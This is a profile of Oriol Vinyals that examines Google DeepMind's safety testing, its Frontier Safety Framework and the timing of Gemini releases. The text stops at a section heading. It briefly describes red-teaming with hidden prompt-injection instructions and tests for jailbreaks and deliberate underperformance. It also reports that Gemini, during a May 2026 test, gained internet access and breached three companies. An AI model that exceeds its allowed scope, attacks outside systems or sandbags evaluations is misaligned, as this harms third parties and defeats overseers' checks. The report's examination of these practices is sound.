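# Oriol Vinyals on responsible AI development and safety at Google DeepMind

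## Vinyals's role at Google DeepMind and who was responsible for safety

Oriol Vinyals (born 1983) is a Spanish machine-learning researcher who was a technical lead of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, until he left the company on 5 August 2026. A technical lead directs a model's research and engineering, alone or with others. Other people headed safety at Google DeepMind, the laboratory where Google builds Gemini. Vinyals has said little in public about safety. Most of what outsiders know about how Gemini is tested comes from Google's documents or from papers he signed with a great many colleagues.

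Vinyals's views on risk still matter because the people who train a frontier model, even if they never sit on a safety committee, make many decisions about it before any reviewer sees it, including much of how it responds when a user asks for something harmful. Gemini models are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The Gemini app alone had more than 950 million monthly users when he left, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, the memos that Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis, the head of the lab, sent to staff that day.

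### Career and departure

Vinyals finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2013 and joined Google the same year. In 2014, he, Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le introduced sequence-to-sequence learning, a method in which a neural network reads one sequence, such as an English sentence, and produces another, such as its French translation. He then moved within Google to DeepMind, where he led AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at grandmaster level. He next led Gemini with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Noam Shazeer, a founder of the chatbot company Character.AI, joined them as a co-lead in August 2024.

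Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Vinyals and Dean left less than two months later. In a farewell note quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*, Vinyals wrote that "a quick email exchange" with Dean had brought him to Google thirteen years earlier, and that Dean was now "challenging me to take the next leap". The leap was to found Discovery Loop, a company that automates machine-learning research, with Dean, Le and the engineer Sanjay Ghemawat.

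Google changed the lab's leadership the same day. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief executive, gave up day-to-day management to become the lab's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, in charge of Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini app. He reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and nobody took Hassabis's old title. Three engineers told Nolan that the change shifted power from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The company also denied that the reorganisation was connected to the departures, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

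By 2026, Kavukcuoglu and a small group of leads, including Vinyals, seem to have been directing Gemini day to day. Hassabis wrote in his memo that the models were "in good hands with Koray and the leads" and had been for a while. He was reassuring his staff, so the remark calls for some caution. But it fits the account of an engineer who told Nolan they could not recall ever seeing Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google responded that Hassabis was present and covered both London and California.

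### From training to release

Google (2025) described its testing practice in a report to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation that collects such reports under a voluntary code for AI developers. The report is the company's own account, but it is fairly detailed.

Staff started with a map of possible harms to safety, privacy and security, and picked out those relevant to a given launch. Developers fine-tuned the model, training it further on selected examples, so that its answers would be helpful and stay within Google's safety guidelines. They also added system instructions, which are standing prompts that specify how the model should respond to users.

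Google then ran safety evaluations, which test, usually before release, whether a model can do or tends to do something harmful. Testers might, for example, give the model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. Google evaluated its frontier models for offensive hacking, persuasion, harms to children, and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself).

Red-teaming is less scripted. People or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that developers can find and fix its faults. For example, a red-teamer might hide an instruction in an email and see whether a model that reads the email obeys it. Google trained AI agents to look for this weakness. It also had one internal team that imitated attackers, using intelligence about real ones, and another that looked for failures in content before a product launched. Outsiders took part through hacking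 events such as DEF CON. According to Google, evaluations deal mainly with risks the company already knows about, while red-teaming can also find new ones.

Independent groups also tested some models. For Gemini 1.5, domain experts and a government body designed their own testing methods. Some worked full-time and others a day or two a week. Their findings went to the internal team and to what Google calls governance groups.

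The lab had a separate set of rules for severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, which describes how it will identify these risks in its models and respond to them. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, all while Vinyals was leading Gemini. The framework is based on critical capability levels (CCLs), which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless further safeguards are in place. A model would reach a CCL, for example, if it gave substantial help to someone building a biological weapon.

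The April 2026 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sorts the misuse thresholds into weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation. It treats misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) together with machine-learning research. The thresholds for machine-learning research concern automated AI research, which Vinyals left Google to work on. In automated AI research, AI systems propose, run and learn from the experiments that improve AI systems.

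The lab ran what it called early warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold meant to go off if a model might reach a CCL before the next round of tests. Testers gave the model extra tools and supporting software, because testing the model alone would understate what people could later build with it. If progress sped up, they could test more often or adjust the alert, and they could call in outside evaluators where they lacked expertise. Under the framework, if a model sets off the alert for hacking, for example, the lab has to prepare tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and stronger filters against misuse.

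Google released models in stages. Staff tried a model first, then trusted testers outside the company, then a small share of users, and Google added countries and languages as it checked that the safeguards held. It released Gemini 2.0 this way; the model's ability to work with several media made its possible outputs more complex. A public release also comes with a model card, a short document describing the model, how its developers tested it and its limits. A Gemini model card, for instance, lists the kinds of input the model accepts, its test scores and its known weaknesses.

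### Who decided on a launch

Google says test results help "inform launch decisions", which is weaker than saying the results determine them. Several people and bodies had a say in whether a finished model was released to the public.

The Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal group, assessed the lab's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's published commitments on AI. As of March 2026, its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president of responsibility. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the council as "advising and partnering with research and product teams". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led a separate AGI Safety Council for extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual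 work. That council also made recommendations, according to a post on preparing for AGI (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The technical work on safety at Google DeepMind had its own leaders. Anca Dragan led AI safety and alignment, where alignment means making models act as their developers intend. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, lists Rohin Shah's title as *AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead*.

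The closest thing to a veto, as opposed to advice, is in the framework. According to ConductAtlas's summary, a model with a critical capability needs a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the lab has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve that case before general release. King told Axios in July 2026, in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, that if the lab reached a critical capability level without the appropriate mitigations, "then we would not be launching". By her account, the rule had not yet blocked a release, and nobody outside the lab could judge how well it would hold when a delay was expensive.

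The April 2026 revision added a section on governance. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* rated the section as thin and objected that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The objection matters here because a technical lead's influence would be hardest to see in internal judgement.

Some of that influence comes with the job. Safety fine-tuning is part of building a model, and Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in a post on its partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute that safety training "goes hand-in-hand with capability development". Whoever directs the building almost inevitably affects how much effort that training gets, when a version is ready for testers, and what developers do about faults that red-teamers report. This influence is inferred, because in its descriptions of the process Google assigns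 the work to teams and councils and does not credit particular safety decisions to Vinyals.

There is less evidence about formal powers, and these accounts don't show whether Vinyals could hold back a model on safety grounds or press for release over a safety leader's doubts. The public description of the Responsibility and Safety Council names only its co-chairs, so it is unclear whether any Gemini lead had a seat. When King said "we would not be launching", she did not say who would make that decision.

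Alex Turner, a researcher on the lab's AI safety team, resigned in June 2026 over a contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. He had argued against it inside the company for months and, Nolan reported, had tried to win Dean as an ally. Turner evidently thought Dean's backing would matter beyond engineering. But Dean was also Google's chief scientist, with 27 years at the company, so this is weak evidence of how much influence staff thought a Gemini lead had from that role alone. Turner's campaign failed, and Nolan's account of it does not mention Vinyals.

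In 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google was moving its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind to put them closer to the models. In August 2026, after Vinyals had left, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave the lab in early September for the division that handles lobbying and public policy.

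The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report. Members feared for their independence. They also feared they would no longer know what Gemini's developers were doing and so would be unable to ask the right questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying, and the company refused. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen their role in the safety of its models. The members' complaint suggests that while Vinyals was a lead, these testers worked close enough to the developers to depend on the contact.

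### Whose view a document records

Vinyals has made few statements of his own on safety, and Google's statements should not be treated as his. His statements in interviews, talks and posts under his own name count as his views. A paper that lists him as an author is weaker evidence, because it shows only that he put his name to it. The Gemini technical reports have hundreds of authors, and people he seldom met may have written the safety passages. Google's frameworks, model cards, blog posts and memos state the company's position. They are evidence of the rules he worked under, but they don't show whether he agreed with them.

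Vinyals's silence on a question doesn't show what he thought about it. He may have had no opinion, expressed one in a meeting, or left the subject to colleagues responsible for it. Such gaps can easily mislead. For example, Pichai's memo of 5 August named Dean and Ghemawat as leaving but did not mention Vinyals, so anyone who read only that memo would have wrongly assumed he was staying.

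## What Vinyals has said about AI risk and responsible release

Vinyals has mostly talked about the risks of AI in passing. His remarks come from career interviews, a speech at his old university and a company podcast, and he was asked few questions about risk.

In February 2022, about a year before work on Gemini began, Vinyals answered eight questions for the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2022). Most were about his career and setbacks, but one asked how his work affected society. He first said that once a system can label images or translate text, it costs little to offer it to everyone. Although the question had not mentioned harm, he then called AI a "double-edged sword" that could have negative effects "unless it's built and used responsibly". He added that DeepMind had teams for technical safety, ethics and public engagement,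 which tried to anticipate and prevent short- and long-term risks. He described himself as "quite optimistic".

Vinyals didn't say which risks he had in mind, or what a researcher in his position should do about them. He led the Deep Learning team at the time, and his answer treated anticipating harm as the work of other teams. That was a fair description of how DeepMind divided the work, and he gave much the same answer nearly four years later.

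The encyclopedia entry *Oriol Vinyals* lists an interview with him in the Spanish newspaper El País, dated 3 December 2022. The headline quotes him as saying that "our generation" will see an AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. This forecast is about capability and doesn't show how worried he was, since people who expect such systems disagree widely about how dangerous they would be.

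### Autonomous agents and the builder's dilemma

By December 2024 he was talking about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. On a Google DeepMind podcast, as The Decoder reported, he compared language models to a computer's central processor and said the next big step was to give them a "digital body" so that they could act independently. This independence creates risks beyond a chatbot's bad advice, since an agent with access to someone's files can delete them.

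On 26 November 2025, the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona, where Vinyals had studied, gave him an honorary doctorate. In his acceptance speech, he chose to talk about automated AI research and described how far this might go. The university's ceremony booklet, *Oriol Vinyals, doctor honoris causa* (2025), prints the speech in Catalan.

Vinyals said it was natural and even necessary for AI researchers to apply AI to their own work and so speed up the science of AI. This led to a question he called profound and unsettling, the *dilema del constructor* (builder's dilemma), which asks whether researchers trying to create intelligence are designing their own obsolescence. He wanted to challenge what he saw as the public's assumption that AI will transform everyone's job except the jobs of those who build it.

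Vinyals defined an AI scientist as a system that independently forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, analyses the data and draws conclusions. It would have full access to computers, data centres and the internet. His team had already seen an agent read a paper, then generate and test an idea that improved on it. They had also asked an experimental agent to build a protein-folding system from scratch, in effect rediscovering AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in hours instead of years. The agent made a plan, read papers, installed software, downloaded data, invented and named a model architecture, and began to program and debug it. It had not recreated AlphaFold, but Vinyals said it was now only a matter of time before an AI did.

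On whether he would then have replaced himself, Vinyals answered with an optimistic and confident "no". A Berkeley professor had once told him that 90 per cent of a doctorate is asking the right question, and he said this would remain the human role. Scientists would run fewer experiments themselves and spend more time choosing what to ask. More people could also become scientists, because the barrier to entry would fall.

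This answer doesn't fit easily with the rest of the speech. A few sentences earlier, he had said his field was about to build systems that could produce entirely new and genuinely creative hypotheses. If they can do that, it isn't obvious why asking good questions should remain a human job. He may have meant that people will still decide which questions are worth answering, which is easier to defend, but he didn't say so explicitly.

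The speech also considers a narrow danger, since the builder's dilemma is about what happens to researchers' jobs. Google DeepMind's own Frontier Safety Framework, by contrast, counts automated AI research among the possible sources of severe harm. Vinyals described a system with unrestricted internet access and didn't mention limits, monitoring or tests it should pass first. He acknowledged "critical challenges" and uncertainty about how the tools would develop, then returned to the benefits in the next sentence.

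Near the end, though, he said that as a scientist with influence and power over the challenges AI will pose, he found it incredibly important to have a life full of love and connection with humanity, so as not to lose sight of what is at stake. He then thanked his family, and he may have meant the remark mainly as a tribute to them. Even so, he was acknowledging that he personally had power over how AI turns out, whereas in 2022 he had pointed to DeepMind's safety and ethics teams.

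### Answers to critical questions

On 27 December 2025, a month after the ceremony, the Catalan newspaper Ara published *Oriol Vinyals* (2025), an interview with much more pointed questions. The English edition reads like a machine translation. It gives his title, vice president of research, as "Vice President of Google DeepMind Search", and it describes the audience as "on the right applauding", probably because the Catalan word for "standing" also means "right". The gist of his answers is probably reliable, but individual words may not be his.

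The interviewer first raised the debate about AI in universities, many of which penalise students for using it. Vinyals replied that all technologies have dual uses, and that AI could give personal tutoring to people who live hours from the nearest university. He said that companies differ in their approach, but that Google "conducts tests before releasing tools to the public and analyzes potential problems". A large education team at Google reviewed concerns like these. The remark about testing is the only one in the interview on release practice, and it is very general. He did not say what Google tests for, who reads the results, or whether a bad result had ever delayed a product.

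He was more forthcoming about errors. When the interviewer objected that not everything people learn from AI is correct, he agreed, and added that people who have learned a subject only from AI can't judge its answers about that subject. Users need knowledge from other sources to question and correct it. He praised a professor at his old university who gives students two AI-generated solutions in an exam and asks them to find the mistakes. But he also predicted, without giving a reason, that AI would stop making mistakes.

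When asked about people who had married an AI or had killed themselves after a chatbot advised them, Vinyals answered that any widely used tool carries "a danger of dual use". He said that a small minority of users would always end up in extreme situations, but that people should keep in mind that most uses are beneficial.

"Dual use" is an odd description of these deaths. The term usually refers to a technology that can serve good or bad purposes, as chemistry can produce fertiliser or explosives, and the harm comes from whoever picks the bad purpose. Someone in despair who talks to a chatbot isn't misusing it. If the chatbot encourages suicide, the fault lies at least partly in how the model responds, which developers can change in training. The answer therefore leaves out the part of the problem closest to his own job. The appeal to minorities isn't very reassuring at Google's scale either.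 The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users by August 2026, so one user in ten thousand would be 95,000 people.

The question combined suicide with marrying a chatbot, and Vinyals's reply, as printed in translation, is two sentences long, so he deserves some allowance. He accepted that the danger was real and that it came with large-scale use. But he had room to mention a safeguard, such as directing users in crisis to human help, and the published answer doesn't include one.

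Vinyals said the models did not feel conscious to him, "at least not today", but he thought they might eventually have some level of consciousness. He called this a pragmatic approach and based it on his impression from using the models. He did not offer a test for consciousness or say what a developer would owe to a conscious model.

In his other answers, he mostly defended the technology. Asked whether AI tools violate intellectual property, he said they learn from existing work and make something new, as artists do. On energy, he conceded that demand was growing exponentially but called the consumption reasonable, and said that Google's chips now used a thirtieth of the power that chips four generations earlier had needed for the same computation. He admitted that the models still worked better in English than in Catalan.

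Vinyals was more careful at home, according to a sidebar to the interview. He told Ara that he did not let his three-year-old daughter use screens because he first wanted to understand how technology affects children. He had, however, asked Gemini to write a version of the AlphaFold story for her nursery, and he read it to the children himself. He was plainly willing to wait for evidence when the possible harm was to a child, but it would be a stretch to infer his view on product launches from a rule for his daughter.

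The last of these occasions was a Google podcast recorded during the company's I/O conference in 2026, at the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind interviewed Vinyals, Dean, Shazeer and Kavukcuoglu. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Kilpatrick does not ask about safety and none of the four raises it. Kilpatrick asked what had disappointed them, and pressed for something more critical. Vinyals eventually said that evaluation was "incredibly hard" and that the field had underappreciated it. He was talking about measuring capability, specifically keeping test questions out of the training data and finding metrics that users agree with. He did not mention tests for dangerous behaviour, though leaked test questions and poor metrics could make those unreliable too.

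The transcript is not reliable enough to attribute remarks precisely. It attributes the same joke about having twins to Vinyals in one place and to Shazeer in another. Mislabeled speakers would not change the general silence on safety, however. When Kilpatrick asked for predictions, Kavukcuoglu and Dean both expected models to help build their successors within a year, and Dean added that researchers would guide the work. Neither they nor Vinyals discussed how this might go wrong.

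### Safety passages in co-authored work

Publications from three of Vinyals's research projects at DeepMind include passages on safety, some more specific than anything in his interviews.

In the January 2019 announcement of AlphaStar, the StarCraft program Vinyals led, the team hoped that similar training could make AI more reliable in safety-critical fields such as energy. Many versions of the program had played one another in a league, so strategies with obvious weaknesses soon lost. The team argued that this selected the approaches least likely to go wrong. However, a league tests a program only against the opponents in it. The same announcement reported that a professional player, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, had beaten a newer prototype in a live match.

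In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed and about twenty co-authors, including Vinyals, introduced Gato, a single neural network that could hold a conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. They warned that people might trust a physical robot too much, and that behaviour learned in one setting, such as fighting moves from an arcade game, could do harm in another. They thought the tools for preventing such harms were underdeveloped and needed more research before anyone deployed agents of this kind. DeepMind was not releasing Gato to users.

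*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system that wrote programs for coding contests, went further. Along with insecure code and effects on programmers' jobs, it lists a longer-term danger that systems able to write code might repeatedly rewrite and improve themselves, and so become much more advanced very quickly. Vinyals's Barcelona speech leaves out this risk, but he is the paper's last author, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work.

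Any of some two dozen people could have drafted the paragraph on self-improvement, so his byline isn't enough to conclude that he shared the worry in 2022 and had dropped it by 2025. At most, he had probably come across the argument and was willing to publish it. Another passage in the paper sounds like him. It suggests that earlier tools that automated part of programming had moved programmers on to more abstract work and opened the field to more people, which is close to his answer to the builder's dilemma.

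### Open letters

At the Barcelona ceremony, Eduard Alarcón, the professor who gave the eulogy, said that UNESCO and manifestos by world-famous figures "like that of Oriol Vinyals" were calling for red lines to prevent unacceptable risks from AI. The Catalan could mean either that Vinyals had signed such a manifesto or only that people of his stature had.

Alarcón's wording closely resembles the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which launched two months before the ceremony and asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Vinyals is not among its featured signatories, and its *Individual Signatories* page did not list him in May 2026. The page did list several of his colleagues, including Alex Turner, the safety researcher who later resigned over the Pentagon contract. The second reading of the eulogy is therefore more likely.

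Vinyals is also not on the list of signatories displayed with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in October 2024, though that list may be incomplete. The one-sentence statement from 2023 says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Legg, Ibrahim, King, Shah and Dragan signed it. The other three people on the Gemini podcast are not on the displayed list either.

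A missing signature is weak evidence of a person's views. People may not sign an open letter because they dislike the wording, avoid public campaigns or never got round to it. The five safety leaders who signed the extinction statement are missing from the red-lines lists, but that doesn't mean they are indifferent to unacceptable risks.

### Does he play down harm?

A critic could reasonably say so based on his answer about suicide. In his defence, interviewers have rarely asked him about harm. The engineers' society asked him an open question about society, and Google's podcast was promoting a model. Only Ara confronted him about serious injury to users.

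This defence works well for the podcast but not for the answer about suicide, because there he was asked. It works only partly for the speech, where he could have raised any danger and chose to talk about researchers becoming obsolete. But an honorary degree ceremony is a strange place to discuss loss of control over AI. And in 2022 he brought up the possibility of harm when he could easily have talked only about benefits, which someone set on avoiding the subject would be unlikely to do.

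Vinyals has raised the general possibility of misuse and the displacement of human work, including his own, without prompting. He discussed wrong answers, energy use, copyright, machine consciousness and suicide because an interviewer brought them up. In the two interviews, the speech and the podcast conversation, he never mentioned biological weapons, AI-assisted hacking, or models that deceive or escape their developers, which are among the dangers that Google DeepMind's framework for severe risks is meant to catch.

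This pattern describes only a handful of occasions. On those occasions, Vinyals played down one grave harm when asked about it directly, and neither he nor his interviewers brought up the most severe risks. He has given other interviews, including a conversation of more than two hours with the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2022 that covered sentience and artificial general intelligence.

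## Safety testing in the Gemini releases and the pressure to ship

Vinyals told Ara that Google tests its tools before releasing them. The main dispute over Gemini's releases while he was a technical lead was about publishing the test results. In spring 2025, people used a new model for weeks before Google published its safety test results.

### Gemini 1.0: the process on paper

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, when Vinyals and Dean were its overall technical leads. The technical report, released the same day, described much the same steps that Google later reported to the OECD. Staff used an assessment of possible benefits and harms to write policies on what the model should not produce, tested the model against those policies, and reduced the faults they found, for instance by filtering the training data. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the work as it progressed.

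The developers ran some tests during training to see whether the model was improving. A group outside the development team ran others at major milestones. It kept the questions from the developers and gave them only the broad findings. Otherwise the developers could have trained the model, even by accident, to pass the tests without making it safer. Partners outside Google also looked for problems that its staff had missed.

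The first version of the report gave some results, including that extra training on factual accuracy cut the share of inaccurate answers by about half, but it said much less about severe risks. In March 2024, Google DeepMind researchers published their tests of the Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion, hacking and self-proliferation, and reported early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. By then, Google's public chatbot had been using the mid-sized model, Pro, for more than three months.

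Google was more cautious with Ultra, the largest model, and held it back until February 2024, saying it first had to finish safety checks, including red-teaming by outsiders. Even so, users had Ultra for about six weeks before they could read the test results on dangerous capabilities.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: when does a release count?

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model. Developers and paying subscribers got it first, and within a week anyone with a free account could use it. Vinyals was then leading Gemini with Dean and Shazeer. Google did not publish a model card at launch. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said in early April that Google had already run safety tests and red-teaming, and would publish the card when the model left its experimental phase.

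The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and critics complained that it contained very little about safety. A fuller version followed on 28 April with results from the tests that the Frontier Safety Framework requires. Google found that the model did not reach any critical capability level, but it did set off the early warning alert for help with hacking.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, said that the company would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, and that the next was due once the 2.5 series was "generally available". The series became generally available on 17 June, twelve weeks after the public first got access.

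In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies had promised to be open about how they assessed the risks of their frontier models and what part outsiders played. The parliamentarians asked the lab to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name outside testers and give the dates of their work. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

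This reply mostly fails to address the signatories' main objection, which was that the results appeared so late. A model can be thoroughly tested without the public learning the results. Google had a reason to wait, since an experimental model may change and a long report on it would soon be out of date. But calling the model experimental did not change how much it could help someone with hacking in March. Outsiders would also have wanted to know about the hacking alert before millions of people had access to the model.

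Google's documentation compared fairly well with its rivals' once Google published it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined how the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 described chemical and biological tests. It counted the three reports among the most detailed available and found that each included useful details missing from the other two.

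Google also began publishing model documentation sooner while Vinyals was still a lead. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day the model went on sale to subscribers. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on severe risks, came out in November, the same month as the model. The parliamentary letter may have contributed to the change, but the Deep Think card came out before the letter.

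### The cybersecurity test of May 2026

During a cybersecurity test in May 2026, Gemini gained access to the internet and breached the security of three companies. Google had confirmed this by 19 September, after a Wall Street Journal investigation, according to Schoon (2026) in *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*.

Vinyals was a technical lead of Gemini in May and left six weeks before the confirmation. His role doesn't show that he took part in the test or had any say in when Google disclosed what had happened.

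The incident shows that testing can cause harm before a release, in this case to other businesses. A company can have good reasons to delay disclosure, such as giving the victims time to repair their systems. But Google took about four months to tell the public, longer than the 90 days that Project Zero, its own team of security researchers, normally gives other software makers to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. The comparison is inexact, because a flaw in a product is not the same as an accident in a test.

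Other laboratories run similar tests and could have benefited from the warning. Schoon mentions comparable incidents involving Anthropic's Claude and an OpenAI test that affected Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI published its own page about the Hugging Face incident.

### Gemini 4 Argon: from threat to threshold

On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu, by then in charge of Gemini, announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that the first Gemini 4 model was "rolling out soon". Vinyals had left eight weeks earlier, so the release is better evidence of the testing system he left behind than of any decision he made.

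Google first gave Argon to a select group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that they could use it without the usual safeguards. Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. Defenders could repair such a flaw, but an attacker with the same model could exploit it.

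The cybersecurity chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how the lab moves from a general concern to a conclusion. It begins with threat models, which describe who might use the AI model to do damage and how. One might describe a criminal with little training who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network. Testers use a threat model like this to decide which skills to measure, since an AI model that explains hacking well may still be unable to carry out an attack.

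Testers then assess the model against the critical capability level for hacking. This includes elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. The chapter also covers independent testing by outsiders and ends with Google's conclusions.

In the report, Google separately assesses how fully the safeguards cover dangerous uses in both hacking and weapons, and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. This assessment matters more as models improve, because the safety case for a model that has reached a critical capability level depends on its safeguards working.

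The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also includes a check for whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately did badly. A model that hid its knowledge of biology would get a low score, and testers who trusted the score would clear a dangerous model.

The chapters on weapons, hacking and manipulation include separate passages on outside testers. The framework does not strictly require this, since Google DeepMind commits to involving external parties only "where required or appropriate", which leaves much of the choice to the company.

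Argon's documentation arrived much sooner than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Kavukcuoglu announced the model's general availability on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a second post with the same main title. Dragan and Popa (2026) published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* two hours later. The full report is dated only October, so the defenders who got early access may have started using the model before the report existed. The public waited days or weeks at most, compared with twelve weeks for the Gemini 2.5 technical report.

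### Falling behind, then four models in seven weeks

Google was under commercial pressure by the summer of 2026. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4* reported in August that Google had led the AI race for a time in autumn 2025, but that OpenAI and Anthropic had since overtaken it. Some of Meta's new models were also beating Gemini on certain tests, and Google's next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, still had no clear release date. A July headline on the same site attributed the delay to disappointing coding ability and reported that Google's shares had fallen 5 per cent. They fell another 5 per cent during trading on the day Vinyals and Dean announced their departure.

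The flagship was reportedly late because it wasn't good enough at programming, so the delay isn't a sign of caution about safety. Google was evidently willing to miss a deadline over quality, but its rule on critical capability levels had never blocked a release as of July, according to King. That may only mean that no model had called for it. The August report names Vinyals among those leaving but does not connect him with the delay.

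When Argon reached the public in October, Reuters described Google as trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays, in a report quoted by Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Kavukcuoglu announced a stronger model, Carbon, on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), and its public release on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). He presented Neon, a mid-range model released on 18 November, in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It was the fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks, according to 杨's *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了* (2026). The other was Hydrogen, a model for fast everyday tasks according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

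Google was proud of this speed. It said Carbon showed "the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward" (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*).

Argon clearly had a full safety report in the month of its general release, but it is unclear whether Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen had one at launch. This matters most for Carbon, which Google called its strongest model and promoted for its skill in cybersecurity. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) lists figures from Google's announcement, including 88.2 per cent on a security test called SEC-bench Pro, with the safeguards switched off. In another test, attackers hid instructions in material the model was reading, and none of the attacks worked. These results are relevant to safety, but they don't show whether Carbon had reached the critical capability level for hacking. Google said it was taking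 part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release.

### Does speed weaken testing?

The main worry about shipping quickly is that it leaves too little time for testing and fixes. Outside testers need weeks with a model to learn how it behaves, and developers need more time to fix what the testers find. If a rival has just released something better, a team has a strong reason to call a fault minor. Tired staff also make mistakes, and Nolan described burnout as well as missed deadlines at Google over the summer. The safety margin built into the framework's alerts also shrinks if models improve faster than the lab expected.

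The release dates alone don't prove this happened. Carbon came four weeks after Argon, and Neon three weeks after Carbon, but Google could have been testing all three at once for months. Models in one family also have much in common, so testers can reuse their methods and learn something about the weaker models from a thorough study of the strongest. This defence is less convincing for Carbon, since it was stronger than the model before it.

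Supporters of frequent releases can argue that they make AI safer. Smaller steps between models make a sudden jump in ability that nobody has prepared for less likely. Real users also try things that testers didn't think of, and a company that starts with a few trusted users can fix a fault before it affects everyone. Google followed this pattern with Argon and Carbon, making each generally available 13 days after announcing it.

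During Argon's early stage, however, defenders who used the model without its safeguards could not find out whether those safeguards worked, though the public would be relying on them two weeks later. These defenders could still learn a great deal about what the model could do and repair their own systems before attackers had access. With Neon, Google held back only a version specialised for security and gave paying customers the main model on the first day.

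Learning from use also works better for some harms than for others. If a model gives bad legal advice, its developers can correct it the following week, but they can't take back instructions for a weapon once somebody has them. Testing for harms like that has to come before release, however gradual the release is. Early discovery also helps other developers only if they hear about it, and after the test in May that took four months.

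Google documented Argon faster and at much greater length than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was further behind its rivals in 2026 than it had been in 2025. That doesn't fit very well with the simple worry that pressure to ship makes safety reports later and thinner. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the testing itself became more hurried, since a long report can describe a short test. If Google met the parliamentarians' request for the dates of outside testing, and published when testers received each model and when they finished, outsiders could see whether testing time was shrinking as the releases came closer together.

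## How his emphasis compares with that of DeepMind's safety leaders

Google DeepMind's safety leaders have written at length about people losing control of AI systems. That danger does not come up in the interviews, speech and podcast in which Vinyals discussed his work. The comparison is a little unfair, because writing about risk was their job and not his. Much of their published work was also co-written, so it shows what several people could agree on.

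### Which dangers matter most

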